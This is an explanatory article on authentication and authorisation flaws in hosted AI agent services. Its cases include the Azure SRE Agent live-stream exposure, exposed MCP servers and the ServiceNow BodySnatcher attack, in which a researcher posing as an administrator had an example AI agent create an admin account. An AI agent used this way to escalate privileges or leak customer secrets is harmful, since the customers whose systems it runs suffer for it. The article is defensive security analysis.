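# Security flaws in cloud-hosted AI agents that expose agent activity

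## What a hosted agent service is and what its activity record holds

In April 2026 Microsoft disclosed a security flaw in Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent it runs in its own cloud to diagnose and repair customers' computer systems. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-32173 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the service did not properly check who was connecting, so an unauthorised attacker could obtain information over the network.

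A hosted agent service is an AI agent, or a platform for building agents, that a provider runs on its own cloud for many customers. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can search logs, run commands and change settings as well as produce text. Microsoft sells both an agent, Azure SRE Agent, and a platform, Foundry, where customers build their own agents. In Foundry, Microsoft supplies roles that control who may create an agent and who may interact with one.

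SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping running software available. On-call engineers read dashboards, error logs and recent code changes, and an agent that takes over part of their job needs to read the same things. When Azure SRE Agent went on general release in March 2026, Microsoft said it could access source code, logs, metrics, traces (records of one request's path through a system), infrastructure state and tools. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the company had used the agent on more than 3,000 services and 1.5 million incidents, up to half of which were resolved without a person. In November, the agent gained built-in connections to Amazon's and Google's clouds in public preview, according to posts on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page, so one agent can now hold a description of systems in three companies'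 data centres.

### From alert to answer

The agent starts work when somebody types a question, a scheduled task comes due, or a monitoring system raises an alert. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) describes preview versions for the chat programs Teams and Slack, so users need not be in Microsoft's portal to ask a question. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent* also mentions background analysis that runs without a prompt.

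In *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, Samaddar (2026) deliberately broke a small web app by shutting off public network access to its database, and published the timings. The alert fired at 07:59:35 one morning in February, and the agent acknowledged it a second later. The agent then ran in a loop in which the model read what it had so far, selected a tool, received the result and selected the next tool. It pulled the web app's configuration and error counts, then queried the application's logs and found that all 80 database calls in the previous half hour had failed. It confirmed that the app could reach the database server over the network, then read the server's configuration and found public access set to "Disabled". The agent proposed three possible fixes. Samaddar approved the fastest, the agent ran two commands, and a last query showed all 65 database calls succeeding.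 The run took about twenty minutes, including six spent waiting for Samaddar's approval.

Microsoft runs the model's reasoning separately from the agent's tools, which run in a small virtual machine reserved for that agent. Each tool call starts a new process that ends with the call. Another service stores the agent's credentials and issues a short-lived one to each tool as needed, and a network proxy checks every outgoing connection. The tools' results go back to the model, which uses them to choose its next step.

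A web page that shows an agent's work in progress needs a server that holds a connection open to the browser and sends each new piece of text over it. Azure SRE Agent does this through a gateway built on SignalR, Microsoft's software for live updates. Microsoft names this gateway as the product affected by CVE-2026-32173.

### The activity record

The activity record is everything a service streams or stores about an agent's work: prompts, replies, reasoning, commands and their output. Customers need this record to find out, for example, why an agent restarted a production server overnight. Microsoft counts this kind of visibility among the "foundational security and governance requirements" for AI in production. A provider therefore can't solve the exposure problem by keeping no record, at least when the agent acts unattended.

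In Azure SRE Agent the record sits in several places at once.

| Part of the record | What it holds | Where, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Live stream | Messages and investigation steps as they happen | The user's browser, during the session |
| Conversation threads | Chat history and investigation records | A separate database for each customer, until someone deletes the thread |
| Session insights | Summaries of symptoms, causes and fixes | Database and the agent's file storage, with no set end |
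| Memory files | Accumulated knowledge, team context, notes on code | The agent's file storage, across sessions |
| Thread files | Users' uploads and generated reports | The agent's file storage, for the life of the thread |
| Audit log | Tool calls, model calls, commands, approvals | The customer's own logging resource |

The audit log is the most detailed of these. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event: the agent's replies, calls to the language model, tool calls, the start and end of each session, decisions about routing work between agents, handoffs from one agent to another, the status of incidents, Azure commands, and people's approvals or refusals. A tool-call entry includes the arguments the agent passed and the result it received. Every entry also has a thread number and a trace number, so anyone with the log can reconstruct a single request from the question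 to the answer.

Microsoft's security overview states that the agent never writes raw query results to persistent storage and discards them when the conversation ends, yet the audit log has a field for tool output. The promise probably covers the agent's own databases and not the log, which belongs to the customer. The overview also describes session insights as synthesised summaries, but Microsoft explains elsewhere that each item in an insight's evaluation refers to actual commands, error codes, resource names or command output, so an insight can contain a secret if it quotes that output.

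### How a password gets in

The following case is invented, but it is modelled on a Microsoft example in which the agent discovers an invalid connection string. A connection string is a line of text that tells a program where its database is and how to log in, and it often includes the password in plain text.

A furniture shop's ordering site starts returning errors at ten past two in the morning because somebody mistyped the name of the database server during the evening's release. An alert starts the agent, which counts the errors, finds that database calls are failing, and lists the app's settings to see which server the app is trying to reach. One of the thirty or so lines returned contains the mistyped server name, the account name and a valid password. The agent reports the typo, the engineer on call approves the correction, and the site is taking orders again by half past two.

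Apart from the typo, nobody made a security mistake that night, but the password has now passed through the model's context and into the tool-output field of the audit log. If the agent displayed the settings it had found, the password also went into the live stream and the stored thread, where it will stay until someone deletes it. The engineer's approval came too late to protect the password, because Microsoft lets read-only commands run immediately and the approval prompt appeared only when the agent was about to change something.

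An agent without permission to list an app's settings can still find the same password in the logs, which every such agent can read. A program that fails to connect to a database sometimes logs an error message containing the whole connection string, including the password.

Microsoft calls credential theft "structurally impossible" in its design and promises that credentials never enter the model's reasoning. That promise concerns the agent's own credentials, which the separate service issues to tools. It does not cover the shop's database password, which is customer data that the service handles like any other line of output. *From Toil to Trust* (siddhigupta, 2026), a guide by a Microsoft employee, lists the service's storage of prompts, responses and analysis data in the agent's region among the things a customer must accept before starting.

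### What the agent is allowed to touch

The harm a leaked record could do depends on what the agent could read, and so on its agent identity, the cloud account under which it acts. On Azure this is a managed identity, a software account whose credentials Azure handles so that no person has to store a password. Microsoft creates two of these identities with every agent. One is for the agent's internal operations. The customer controls the other, which the agent uses for nearly all its work on the customer's systems.

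Customers give that identity its powers by choosing resource groups (folders of related cloud resources) and one of two permission levels, which Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* sets out:

- Reader provides monitoring roles plus read access suited to the kinds of resource in the group. Microsoft recommends it for diagnosis.
- Privileged provides the same monitoring roles plus "contributor" roles, which let the agent change those resources directly.

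Four roles come with both levels. Three of them let the agent view resources, query logs and read metrics in the chosen groups. The fourth, Monitoring Contributor, applies to the whole subscription, the larger account that contains the groups, and lets the agent close alerts and update monitoring settings. So even a Reader agent is not strictly read-only, and its access extends somewhat beyond the groups the customer picked. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* warns that customers can remove the agent's access to entire resource groups but cannot remove individual permissions.

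A Reader agent that needs to make a change can use on-behalf-of access, which temporarily gives it a human user's permissions with that user's approval. For example, if an engineer wants to run more copies of an app and the agent's identity doesn't have permission to add them, the command fails and the page shows a button for granting the user's own permissions. Only someone with the agent's Administrator role can grant them, and only from a work or school account. The service then reruns the command with that person's credentials. Microsoft encrypts the resulting token and stores it with the approval. In a long investigation, the agent reuses the token from that one approval for every operation in the task, then returns to its own identity.

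An agent with permission to change Azure infrastructure may still need approval. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, an agent in Review mode waits for an administrator's approval before it makes a change, while an agent in Autonomous mode makes the change and reports it afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, but incident plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, which a customer who checked only the agent's main setting may not expect. An agent in Review mode can still send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval.

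Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* calls these role permissions "the primary security boundary" on what the agent can do, but they do not limit who sees the results. Anyone who obtains the activity record can read those results without a role on the database, the logs or the code, because the agent has already used its own role to get them.

Some designs narrow this gap by giving the agent no standing identity of its own. The Observability Agent, another hosted agent from Microsoft, reads data under the identity of whoever is asking and keeps conversations for up to 30 days. The on-demand version of Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft introduced in November 2026, also works as the user, makes no changes, and deletes its sandbox when the session ends. A record made this way contains only what the person asking could already see. However, such an agent cannot start work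 on its own in the middle of the night, and many customers want an agent mainly for that purpose.

### Who may read the record

People often confuse the names of the checks that should protect an activity record. Authentication establishes who a caller is, using an access token, which is a signed, time-limited credential that identifies the caller and the service it is for. Authorisation determines what that caller may see or do. Object-level authorisation checks the caller's right to the particular conversation, project or file requested. Many customer organisations share a cloud service, each in its own separate space, called a tenant. A service that authenticates every caller correctly but lacks object-level authorisation can give one tenant's records to another tenant's users.

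Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes four roles for Azure SRE Agent. A Reader can view threads, logs and incidents. A Standard User can also chat with the agent and request actions. An Author builds custom agents and response plans, and an Administrator approves what the agent proposes. Owning the Azure subscription does not by itself grant any of these rights, although the portal offers owners a shortcut to the Administrator role. If a user clicks a button for an action their role does not cover, the server refuses the request. Security depends on this refusal because a caller can contact the server without using the web page.

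These rights apply to an agent as a whole. Microsoft defines the Reader role as covering all of the agent's data, including chats. An auditor at the furniture shop who has that role but no access to the database could open the thread from that night and might well find the password there. The access model allows this by design, which gives some idea of what a failed check could expose. Checks at different points can fail independently. Four months after the April disclosure, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded a missing authorisation check in the same product, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10.

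A failed access check means the service itself gives an activity record to a caller it should have refused. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, such as in a log line or a support ticket, and the text misleads the model into leaking data while every access check works correctly. No check fails either when a user publishes a chat on purpose, even if strangers later find the link and read details the user had forgotten were there.

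## Authenticated but not authorised: the Azure SRE Agent flaw

Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, described CVE-2026-32173 in the post *How We Could Watch Your Azure SRE Agent In Real Time* (2026). According to the security vendor SecurityV0, Tsarimi showed that anyone with a free account in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory and login service, could connect to another customer's agent and watch it work. The account could belong to any organisation, including one the attacker had just set up. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

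Microsoft would issue an outside attacker a genuine access token, and the agent's gateway would accept it, so the attacker did not need to steal a password or forge a credential.

### Why a stranger could get a valid token

Before a program can accept Microsoft logins, its developer has to register it in Entra ID. This app registration includes a setting for whose accounts may use the program. Microsoft says new registrations are single-tenant by default, so only accounts in the developer's own organisation can sign in. Switching the registration to multi-tenant opens the program to everyone with a work or school account from Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Modify the accounts supported by an application*.

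Azure SRE Agent almost certainly needs the multi-tenant setting, because its customers' engineers have accounts in their own companies' directories and the narrower setting would admit only Microsoft staff. SecurityV0 puts more of the blame on the registration, which it considers the first thing that failed, and advises companies to audit every multi-tenant registration that guards a single tenant's data. That is good advice for internal tools, but a provider with thousands of outside users will still have a registration open to people it hasn't authorised, and its own code has to reject them.

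An Entra ID token is text containing the information that code needs, in fields Microsoft calls claims, and a digital signature. The audience claim (*aud*) names the service the token is for. The issuer (*iss*) and tenant (*tid*) claims identify the directory that authenticated the caller, and the object claim (*oid*) identifies the individual account. According to Microsoft's guide for outside developers, a token lasts between 60 and 90 minutes by default. Tokens for Microsoft's own services can differ in detail, but SecurityV0 reports that the ones in this case included a tenant claim.

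Entra ID signs each token with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so a service can detect any alteration. An attacker can't replace the tenant ID in their token with the victim's without invalidating the signature. When the gateway opened the connection, it therefore had reliable evidence that the caller came from another organisation.

### The checks the gateway made and the ones it left out

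The gateway confirmed that the token was valid and that its audience was Azure SRE Agent. Without the audience check, a token obtained for an unrelated application would also work on the agent, an error known as the confused deputy problem. But neither check depends on which customer owns the agent.

The gateway also did not check whether the caller belonged to the tenant that owned the agent, had any right to that particular agent, or held a role on the agent's Azure resource (its entry in the customer's subscription). Any one of these checks would have stopped an outside account.

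Suppose the furniture shop from the earlier example is Harrow Furniture, and its agent is investigating the broken ordering site one night. Three people try to connect: Harrow's on-call engineer, a clerk in Harrow's warehouse, and a stranger who has created a free directory under the name Brightwater Consulting. The tenant and account numbers here are shortened, since real ones are long strings of letters and digits.

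| | Harrow's engineer | Harrow's clerk | Brightwater's stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Audience (*aud*) | Azure SRE Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
| Tenant (*tid*) | 4471 | 4471 | 9026 |
| Account (*oid*) | 118 | 350 | 001 |
| Role on Harrow's agent (not in the token; the service looks it up) | Standard User | None | None |

The gateway acted only on the first two rows, which are the same for all three people. To refuse the stranger, it needed only to compare the agent's tenant (4471) with the token's tenant (9026) and close the connection because they differed. Microsoft gives outside developers the same rule: "Never allow data in one tenant to be accessed from another tenant."

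The comparison has to use the tenant number rather than a more readable identifier, such as the caller's email address. Microsoft warns that a tenant's administrators can control the email claim, so the stranger, as Brightwater's administrator, could control it.

The clerk would pass the tenant comparison, so only the role lookup keeps the clerk from watching the agent list the ordering site's settings, including the database password. Microsoft calls tenant validation "the first step" for this reason. It adds that a service that checks only the tenant and whether an account number is present could let in every person and every service principal (an account that belongs to a program) in the tenant.

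### What the broadcast added

The omissions would have done less damage if the gateway had answered requests one at a time. A caller would then have had to specify each item, such as a particular conversation thread, and the service could have rejected any of those requests.

Azure SRE Agent's gateway pushed events out instead. SignalR, the live-update software behind the gateway, lets developers send an event to every connected client or only to a named group. According to SecurityV0, the gateway had no group filter, so it sent each event to everyone connected to that agent. A stranger who got past the initial check received events for as long as the connection stayed open, without needing to know a thread number or ask the agent anything.

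Sending events to groups would have contained the failure, provided that the service checked people's rights before adding them to a group. If the gateway had put Harrow's engineer in a group for that night's thread and sent the events only to that group, the stranger could still have connected but would have received none of them.

The flaw exposed nearly all of the agent's activity as it happened, including its internal reasoning and the full arguments of every command. In the researchers' own test environment, the commands' output included deployment credentials for live web applications. Such credentials let their holder publish new code to an application, so someone who only watched could have gained the means to change a customer's systems. Microsoft's title for the flaw, "Information Disclosure", is accurate but doesn't convey this risk.

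SecurityV0 describes viewing live sessions only, and does not report access to stored threads or memory files. A stranger would have had to be connected while the agent was working. This limits exposure for an agent that is idle most of the week, but much less so during a long outage, when the agent is reading the most.

Tsarimi's test shows that the access worked and what kind of data it yielded, but not that anyone read a real customer's stream. The day after Microsoft published the CVE record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a note listing exploitation as "none", although it also judged that an attacker could automate the attack. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), a security firm's page on the flaw, lists Microsoft's exploitation status as "Not Exploited" and links no known exploits. These entries mean that nobody had reported an attack, but they can't rule one out, because a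 listener who only receives data may leave few traces.

### Earlier cases at Microsoft

Microsoft had made this mistake before. In early 2023 the cloud security company Wiz scanned the internet for applications on two Azure hosting services and found that about a quarter of the multi-tenant ones gave outsiders access. TechTarget put the total at roughly 1,300 applications from more than 500 organisations.

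Some of the exposed programs belonged to Microsoft. Wiz's *BingBang* describes how researchers created a user in their own tenant and logged in to a Microsoft site called Bing Trivia, which turned out to be an editing tool for Bing's search results. As a test, they replaced *Dune* with *Hackers* at the top of the results for "best soundtracks", and the change appeared on Bing immediately. They then found that a script planted in the results could expose a visitor's Office 365 emails and documents, though they tested this only on their own account. They could also enter other Microsoft programs, including a service for sending notifications to the company's developers and a store of more than four exabytes of internal files.

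Wiz traced the problem to confusion over who was responsible for authorisation. The hosting services offered one-click login, but it only checked that a token was valid. Developers had to decide which token holders to admit, and many didn't know that.

Microsoft's *Guidance on potential misconfiguration of authorization of multi-tenant applications* (2023) reported that the company had corrected its applications and confirmed that no unintended access had occurred. Microsoft also gave developers on one of the hosting services the option to admit only approved tenants. It changed the directory to stop issuing tokens to client programs that had no registration in the tenant owning the application, and had applied this change to more than 99% of customers' applications.

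The change did not deal with tokens from the caller's own tenant. In *Consent & Compromise*, Bernard (2025) found 1,406 Microsoft sites that used Entra ID for login. Of these, 176 were multi-tenant, and 22 of those let an outside account reach internal data. One was an engineering portal where a search for "password" returned 13,252 results. Another let Bernard run code on servers that build Microsoft software. Every token correctly named Bernard's own tenant as its source, but the applications did not check which tenant was named.

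Bernard attributes the problem to how large companies divide work. One team writes the application and another registers it in the directory, so each can believe it has done its part. This seems plausible, and it would also explain why Microsoft's published guidance did not end the problem at Microsoft itself. In January 2025, when Bernard was submitting most of the reports, Microsoft had an internal team looking for applications with this problem. A little over a year later, the company disclosed the same kind of gap in Azure SRE Agent.

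Most of the applications that Wiz and Bernard accessed were internal tools, so their owners could fix the flaw by switching the registration to single-tenant. Azure SRE Agent has outside customers, so Microsoft instead had to add the missing comparison to the service.

A routine automated test could have caught the omission before release, because Azure SRE Agent's gateway would have failed it. The UK's Ministry of Justice asks its developers to write such tests, which supply a wrong tenant and confirm that the program refuses it. It also asks them to keep a list of permitted tenants and to check the tenant claim again in the program's own code.

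### Authentication or authorisation?

Microsoft classified CVE-2026-32173 as CWE-287, "improper authentication". NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, added a different weakness type, CWE-863, "incorrect authorization". CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-32173* (2026), a copy of the NIST entry, shows which organisation assigned each type. Entries in public databases, such as cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-32173*, list both without comment.

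According to MITRE's *CWE-287*, improper authentication occurs when a product fails to prove a user's claimed identity. That did not happen in the example, because the stranger really was account 001 at Brightwater Consulting, as claimed. The gateway correctly established the caller's identity but then did not use it.

Microsoft's label can still be defended. A directory can confirm the identities only of its own organisation's people, so Harrow's agent should accept only identities confirmed by Harrow's directory. On this view, a gateway that accepts Brightwater's token has not authenticated the caller in any sense that matters to Harrow. Bernard wrote of being "authenticated & authorized, only by the wrong authority". Microsoft's guide for developers lists comparing the issuer and tenant as a step in validating a token. The Ministry of Justice wants programs to return error 401 for a wrong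 tenant, which Microsoft assigns to failed authentication, rather than 403, the error for insufficient permission.

The defence works for the tenant comparison, but not for the other two checks that the gateway left out. Whether a known person may open this agent, and whether that person holds a role on its resource, are questions of authorisation under any definition. A repair that followed Microsoft's label strictly could block Brightwater but still admit Harrow's clerk.

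NIST's choice is better, though probably not the best available. GCVE's *CWE-863* covers a product that performs an authorisation check incorrectly, so it applies only if the gateway performed one. Microsoft says a service must validate a token's audience, among other things, to make its authorisation logic secure, so NIST could reasonably treat the audience check as an incomplete authorisation check. Yet every token for the service has the same audience, so checking it cannot distinguish callers who should have access from those who should not.

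A third MITRE entry, *CWE-862* ("missing authorization"), fits more closely. It applies when a product makes no authorisation check. In MITRE's example, a message board checks a user's password, then displays any private message whose number the user supplies, without checking whom the message is addressed to. Azure SRE Agent did much the same with a live stream, but its users didn't have to supply a number.

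MITRE discourages using CWE-287 to classify real vulnerabilities because people often misuse it where a narrower entry would apply. The narrower entries it suggests first cover weak authentication and authentication missing from a critical function, neither of which describes a service that verified a genuine token.

The labels matter because people and programs act on them. *CVE-2026-32173*, an AI-generated entry from the security company SentinelOne, states that attackers could get in "without valid credentials". It recommends multi-factor authentication, but the stranger could have switched that on for the Brightwater account and passed it every time. It also recommends searching the logs for successful access without a valid credential, which would have found nothing because the stranger's credential was valid. Its last recommendation is that customers apply Microsoft's latest update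 immediately, although Microsoft runs the service and had already fixed the flaw.

An engineer who treats the flaw as missing authorisation has a more useful task, which is to find every route by which the activity record leaves the service and make sure each one checks the caller's rights before sending data. SecurityV0 recommends comparing the token's tenant with the agent's owner before the service admits a connection to a broadcast group, and making that check a condition of passing code review. Harrow would also need the role lookup.

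### The August flaw in the same service

Microsoft used the words "missing authorization" for CVE-2026-62830, the August 2026 flaw. According to the one-sentence public description, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw "allows an authorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network".

The April flaw let an "unauthorized" attacker obtain information. To use the August flaw, an attacker needed some access already but could gain more, with a high impact on data and the running of systems as well as on secrecy, which is why its score was close to the maximum. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for August 2026* (2026) lists the August flaw among the vulnerabilities that Microsoft considers less likely to be exploited.

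The one-sentence description of the August flaw doesn't specify what "authorized" means. A small clue is that in April Microsoft called an attacker unauthorised even though that person held a valid Entra ID account. If Microsoft used the word the same way in August, the attacker needed more than an account, perhaps a minor role on an agent. Someone with the Reader role might then have been able to do what only an Administrator should, or a customer with their own agent might have been able to reach another customer's. The difference matters to customers because the attacker would be a colleague in the first case and a stranger in the second.

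*CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow* (Callahan, 2026), an article on the news site Forkast, places the flaw in on-behalf-of access, the feature that lends the agent a human user's permissions. It concludes that an attacker inherits the agent's own permissions across everything it manages. This account is best read as inference, because the article cites no source for the mechanism and the CVE record does not mention on-behalf-of access. The conclusion also fits the mechanism poorly, since an attacker who abused on-behalf-of access would be expected to gain the permissions of the human who had approved it, not those of the agent identity. The feature is still a plausible location for the flaw, because the service uses it to extend an agent's permissions, and a missing check on who may approve a request would match Microsoft's description.

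Azure SRE Agent runs in Microsoft's cloud, and Tsarimi had shown that outsiders could reach its gateway. Four months later, Halo Security's *Azure SRE Agent Missing Authorization Privilege Escalation* still rated the product only two out of five for likely exposure to the internet, on the grounds that companies usually deploy such tools inside their own networks. Callahan reports that Microsoft has fixed the August flaw on its own servers and that nobody has published a working attack.

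## Missing and false identity checks

Azure SRE Agent's gateway identified its callers correctly, but in 2025 part of ServiceNow's platform had a more basic flaw: it accepted the identity a caller claimed without verifying it. Many smaller agent and tool servers don't require callers to identify themselves.

### A shared secret and an email address

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that large companies use for internal tasks, such as filing support tickets and ordering hardware. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, also works inside Slack and Teams, so employees can do these things without logging in to ServiceNow. The chatbot therefore has to identify the user from what those apps send.

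Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that one group of connections to ServiceNow checked users' identities badly. According to AppOmni, a connecting program first presents a fixed secret as its password. ServiceNow then matches the program's user to a ServiceNow account, a step it calls auto-linking.

ServiceNow shipped its connections for AI agents with the same secret in every customer's system, so anyone who learned the secret could use it on any customer with those connections active. Auto-linking on these connections required only an email address, so a caller who supplied the secret and an administrator's email address was treated as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

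An attacker needed both the secret and the email address to be treated as an authenticated user. With both, the attacker could bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, and single sign-on, a company's central login. This worked because those checks happen at login, and the attacker never logged in. ServiceNow's software could also require a second factor during linking, but ServiceNow hadn't required one for the new connections.

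The flaw is CVE-2025-12420, also known as BodySnatcher. AppOmni lists two affected components:

| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The official record from the CVE Program (2026) differs slightly, giving 5.0.26 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents.

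Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, according to The Hacker News, and emailed its customers. The CVE record followed on 12 January 2026, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni says cloud-hosted customers don't need to do anything, but ServiceNow says in the CVE record that it also sent updates to "hosted customers with unique configurations", who should check that they installed them. According to Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers.

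### What the agent added

Costello considers the risk from this impersonation flaw "relatively minimal" without an AI agent. A traditional Virtual Agent conversation follows a prewritten script. An attacker posing as an administrator could at most ask human support staff for something like a new account, and couldn't see their answer, because ServiceNow sent replies to an address the attacker didn't control.

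Costello then found an internal route from the chatbot to ServiceNow's AI agents. An agent had to be active, and the impersonated user needed permission to run it, but it did not have to be deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow had installed the same example agents for every customer of the agent software, and one of them could create records in any table of the customer's database, including those for user accounts and roles. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in.

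The agent requested confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see these requests but could still send an approval, which the service treated as coming from the administrator. Human approval, which Azure SRE Agent also relies on, works only if the service correctly identifies the person approving.

A stranger connected to Azure SRE Agent could watch its activity but not give orders. Costello could at first only give orders, but the new administrator account, once it worked, could presumably open the agents' activity records along with everything else.

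ServiceNow classified the flaw as CWE-250, "execution with unnecessary privileges". This describes the example agent well enough, but the caller's identity was false, so "improper authentication", Microsoft's label for the Azure SRE Agent flaw, would fit better. Anyone who counts authentication failures by weakness type will therefore miss ServiceNow's flaw.

Costello calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so the ranking warrants some caution, but the demonstration did start without an account and end with administrator access. In response, ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the powerful example agent. Costello considers this a partial fix because customers can build equally powerful agents and link accounts with equally weak checks. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor for linking, reviewing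 new agents before release and switching off unused agents.

### Why tool servers go online without a login

Agents get many of their abilities from tool servers, programs that offer functions such as looking up an order. Agents usually connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server can run on the user's computer, where the agent's software starts it and communicates with it directly. It needs no login there because outsiders cannot reach it over the network. An MCP server can also run as a network service, called a remote server, which anyone who finds the address can call unless the server checks who is calling.

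Suppose a developer at Harrow Furniture writes an MCP server that looks up customers' orders and runs it on her laptop. Harrow's agent runs in the cloud and can't reach the laptop, so she moves the server to a hosting platform with a single command. The platform gives it a public web address, and nothing requires her to add a login. The server still connects to the order database with its own password, so without a login it will fetch any order for any caller.

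Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, blames missing identity checks more on the default setup than on careless individuals. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began as a tool for local use, and Padilla says the standard way to start a new project produces a network server with no login. The official MCP specification still describes authorisation as "OPTIONAL".

The rules for servers that do use authorisation have also changed quickly. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace them from no requirement in 2024 to a framework built on OAuth in March 2025. OAuth is a standard that lets people give one program access to their account in another without sharing their password. Three months later, a revision required servers to check that each token was meant for them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many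 developers built the minimum needed to connect and left the security checks for later.

### How many are open

In May 2026 Microsoft reported that 15% of remote MCP servers were "severely insecure", meaning that they let callers reach sensitive internal data and operations without logging in. Its examples include ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. Like Harrow's server, these servers acted with their own permissions instead of the caller's. The figure comes from Microsoft's cloud security product, and the company does not say how many servers it is based on.

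Zhou and colleagues found a much higher share, with 3,233 of 7,973 live MCP servers (40.55%) offering tools without any authentication. They found the servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's, which counted only servers that gave access to something sensitive. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer-management server that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

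Padilla's headline figure of 91.8% is the share of 414 servers that lacked OAuth, but some of those servers used another kind of credential, such as a fixed key. In the one scan for which Padilla counted servers that required no credential, 106 of 464 (23%) required none. The number of servers open to outsiders may be somewhat higher, since Padilla found fixed keys that were predictable or even empty. Three days later, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, so any such count quickly goes out of date.

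Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth logins and found at least one flaw in every one. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. These servers are probably less secure than average, because the researchers could not test another 316 that had strict company access controls.

Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes the security company Intruder's scan of AI software more broadly. The researchers searched the public logs of web security certificates for host names that began with "ai." or "llm.", or that matched popular AI products, and found about two million hosts with a million exposed services. The method misses any server with an uninformative name or no name, and Marr calls the result "merely a slice of what's out there". The proportions it found can't be generalized to the whole internet, but they allow a rough comparison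 between products.

| Product | Use | Found online | Open without login | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running language models | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Building agent workflows | Over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Building agent workflows | Over 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Marr writes that AI infrastructure was more exposed than any other software Intruder had investigated. That may be true on average, but about one in 500 servers was open for the product with the most servers in the table. The consequences of exposure also differ. Ollama does not store conversations, so an open server mainly lets strangers use a model for free. The open Flowise servers revealed agents' prompts and workflows, and one listed the names of its saved credentials, though not their values. Elsewhere, the researchers could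 read a user's chat history.

Other surveys deserve less weight. In *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, Paganini (2026) reports that a VPN company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an "HTTP authentication gate". That figure probably leaves out products with their own login page, so the other 98% were not necessarily open. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but the researchers judged those ratings unreliable.

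### Probing within hours

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, included an older server program with authentication switched off. According to the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), anyone who could reach this server could list its agents and start the workflow its owner had set up. They could not change the workflow's instructions, but they could run it repeatedly at the owner's expense and receive whatever it returned.

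GitHub published the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-44338, at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that monitoring systems run by the security company Sysdig recorded the first request aimed at PraisonAI at 17:40, three hours and 44 minutes later. An automated scanner labelled "CVE-Detector/1.0" requested the list of agents, which was enough to confirm the flaw, but never started a workflow. Clark presents the episode as part of a trend of rapid exploitation, though Sysdig recorded only reconnaissance.

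The starting time is also debatable, because the US vulnerability database had published the flaw on 8 May, about three days before the scanner arrived. Either way, an owner who checked for security updates once a week could easily have been too late. The owner would also struggle to find out afterwards whether anyone had got in, because a stranger's successful request looks the same as a legitimate one in the application's own logs.

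PraisonAI fixed the old server in version 4.6.34. However, a tool in the same package still generated new servers with authentication off by default until version 4.6.40, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026). In June a researcher found a third part of PraisonAI that ran agents for callers who had not logged in, according to GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026).

### Provider fault or customer misconfiguration

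ServiceNow was plainly at fault for BodySnatcher, because it chose the secret, installed it for its customers and set the rules for linking accounts. The company that left its customer records on an open MCP server was responsible for that exposure, although Zhou and colleagues obtained a CVE number for that case too. Responsibility is less clear for PraisonAI, because the user ran the server but the project had chosen the setting.

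Mage AI is a platform for building data and AI pipelines. Its official installation package for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, put the control page on the internet with no login by default. From that page, a visitor could run commands with almost complete control over the whole group of machines, and attackers did. Microsoft includes Mage AI among its examples of open AI services, which it calls "exploitable misconfigurations" and attributes to users' configuration choices, but this exposure came from the package's default settings rather than users' choices. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned authentication on by default.

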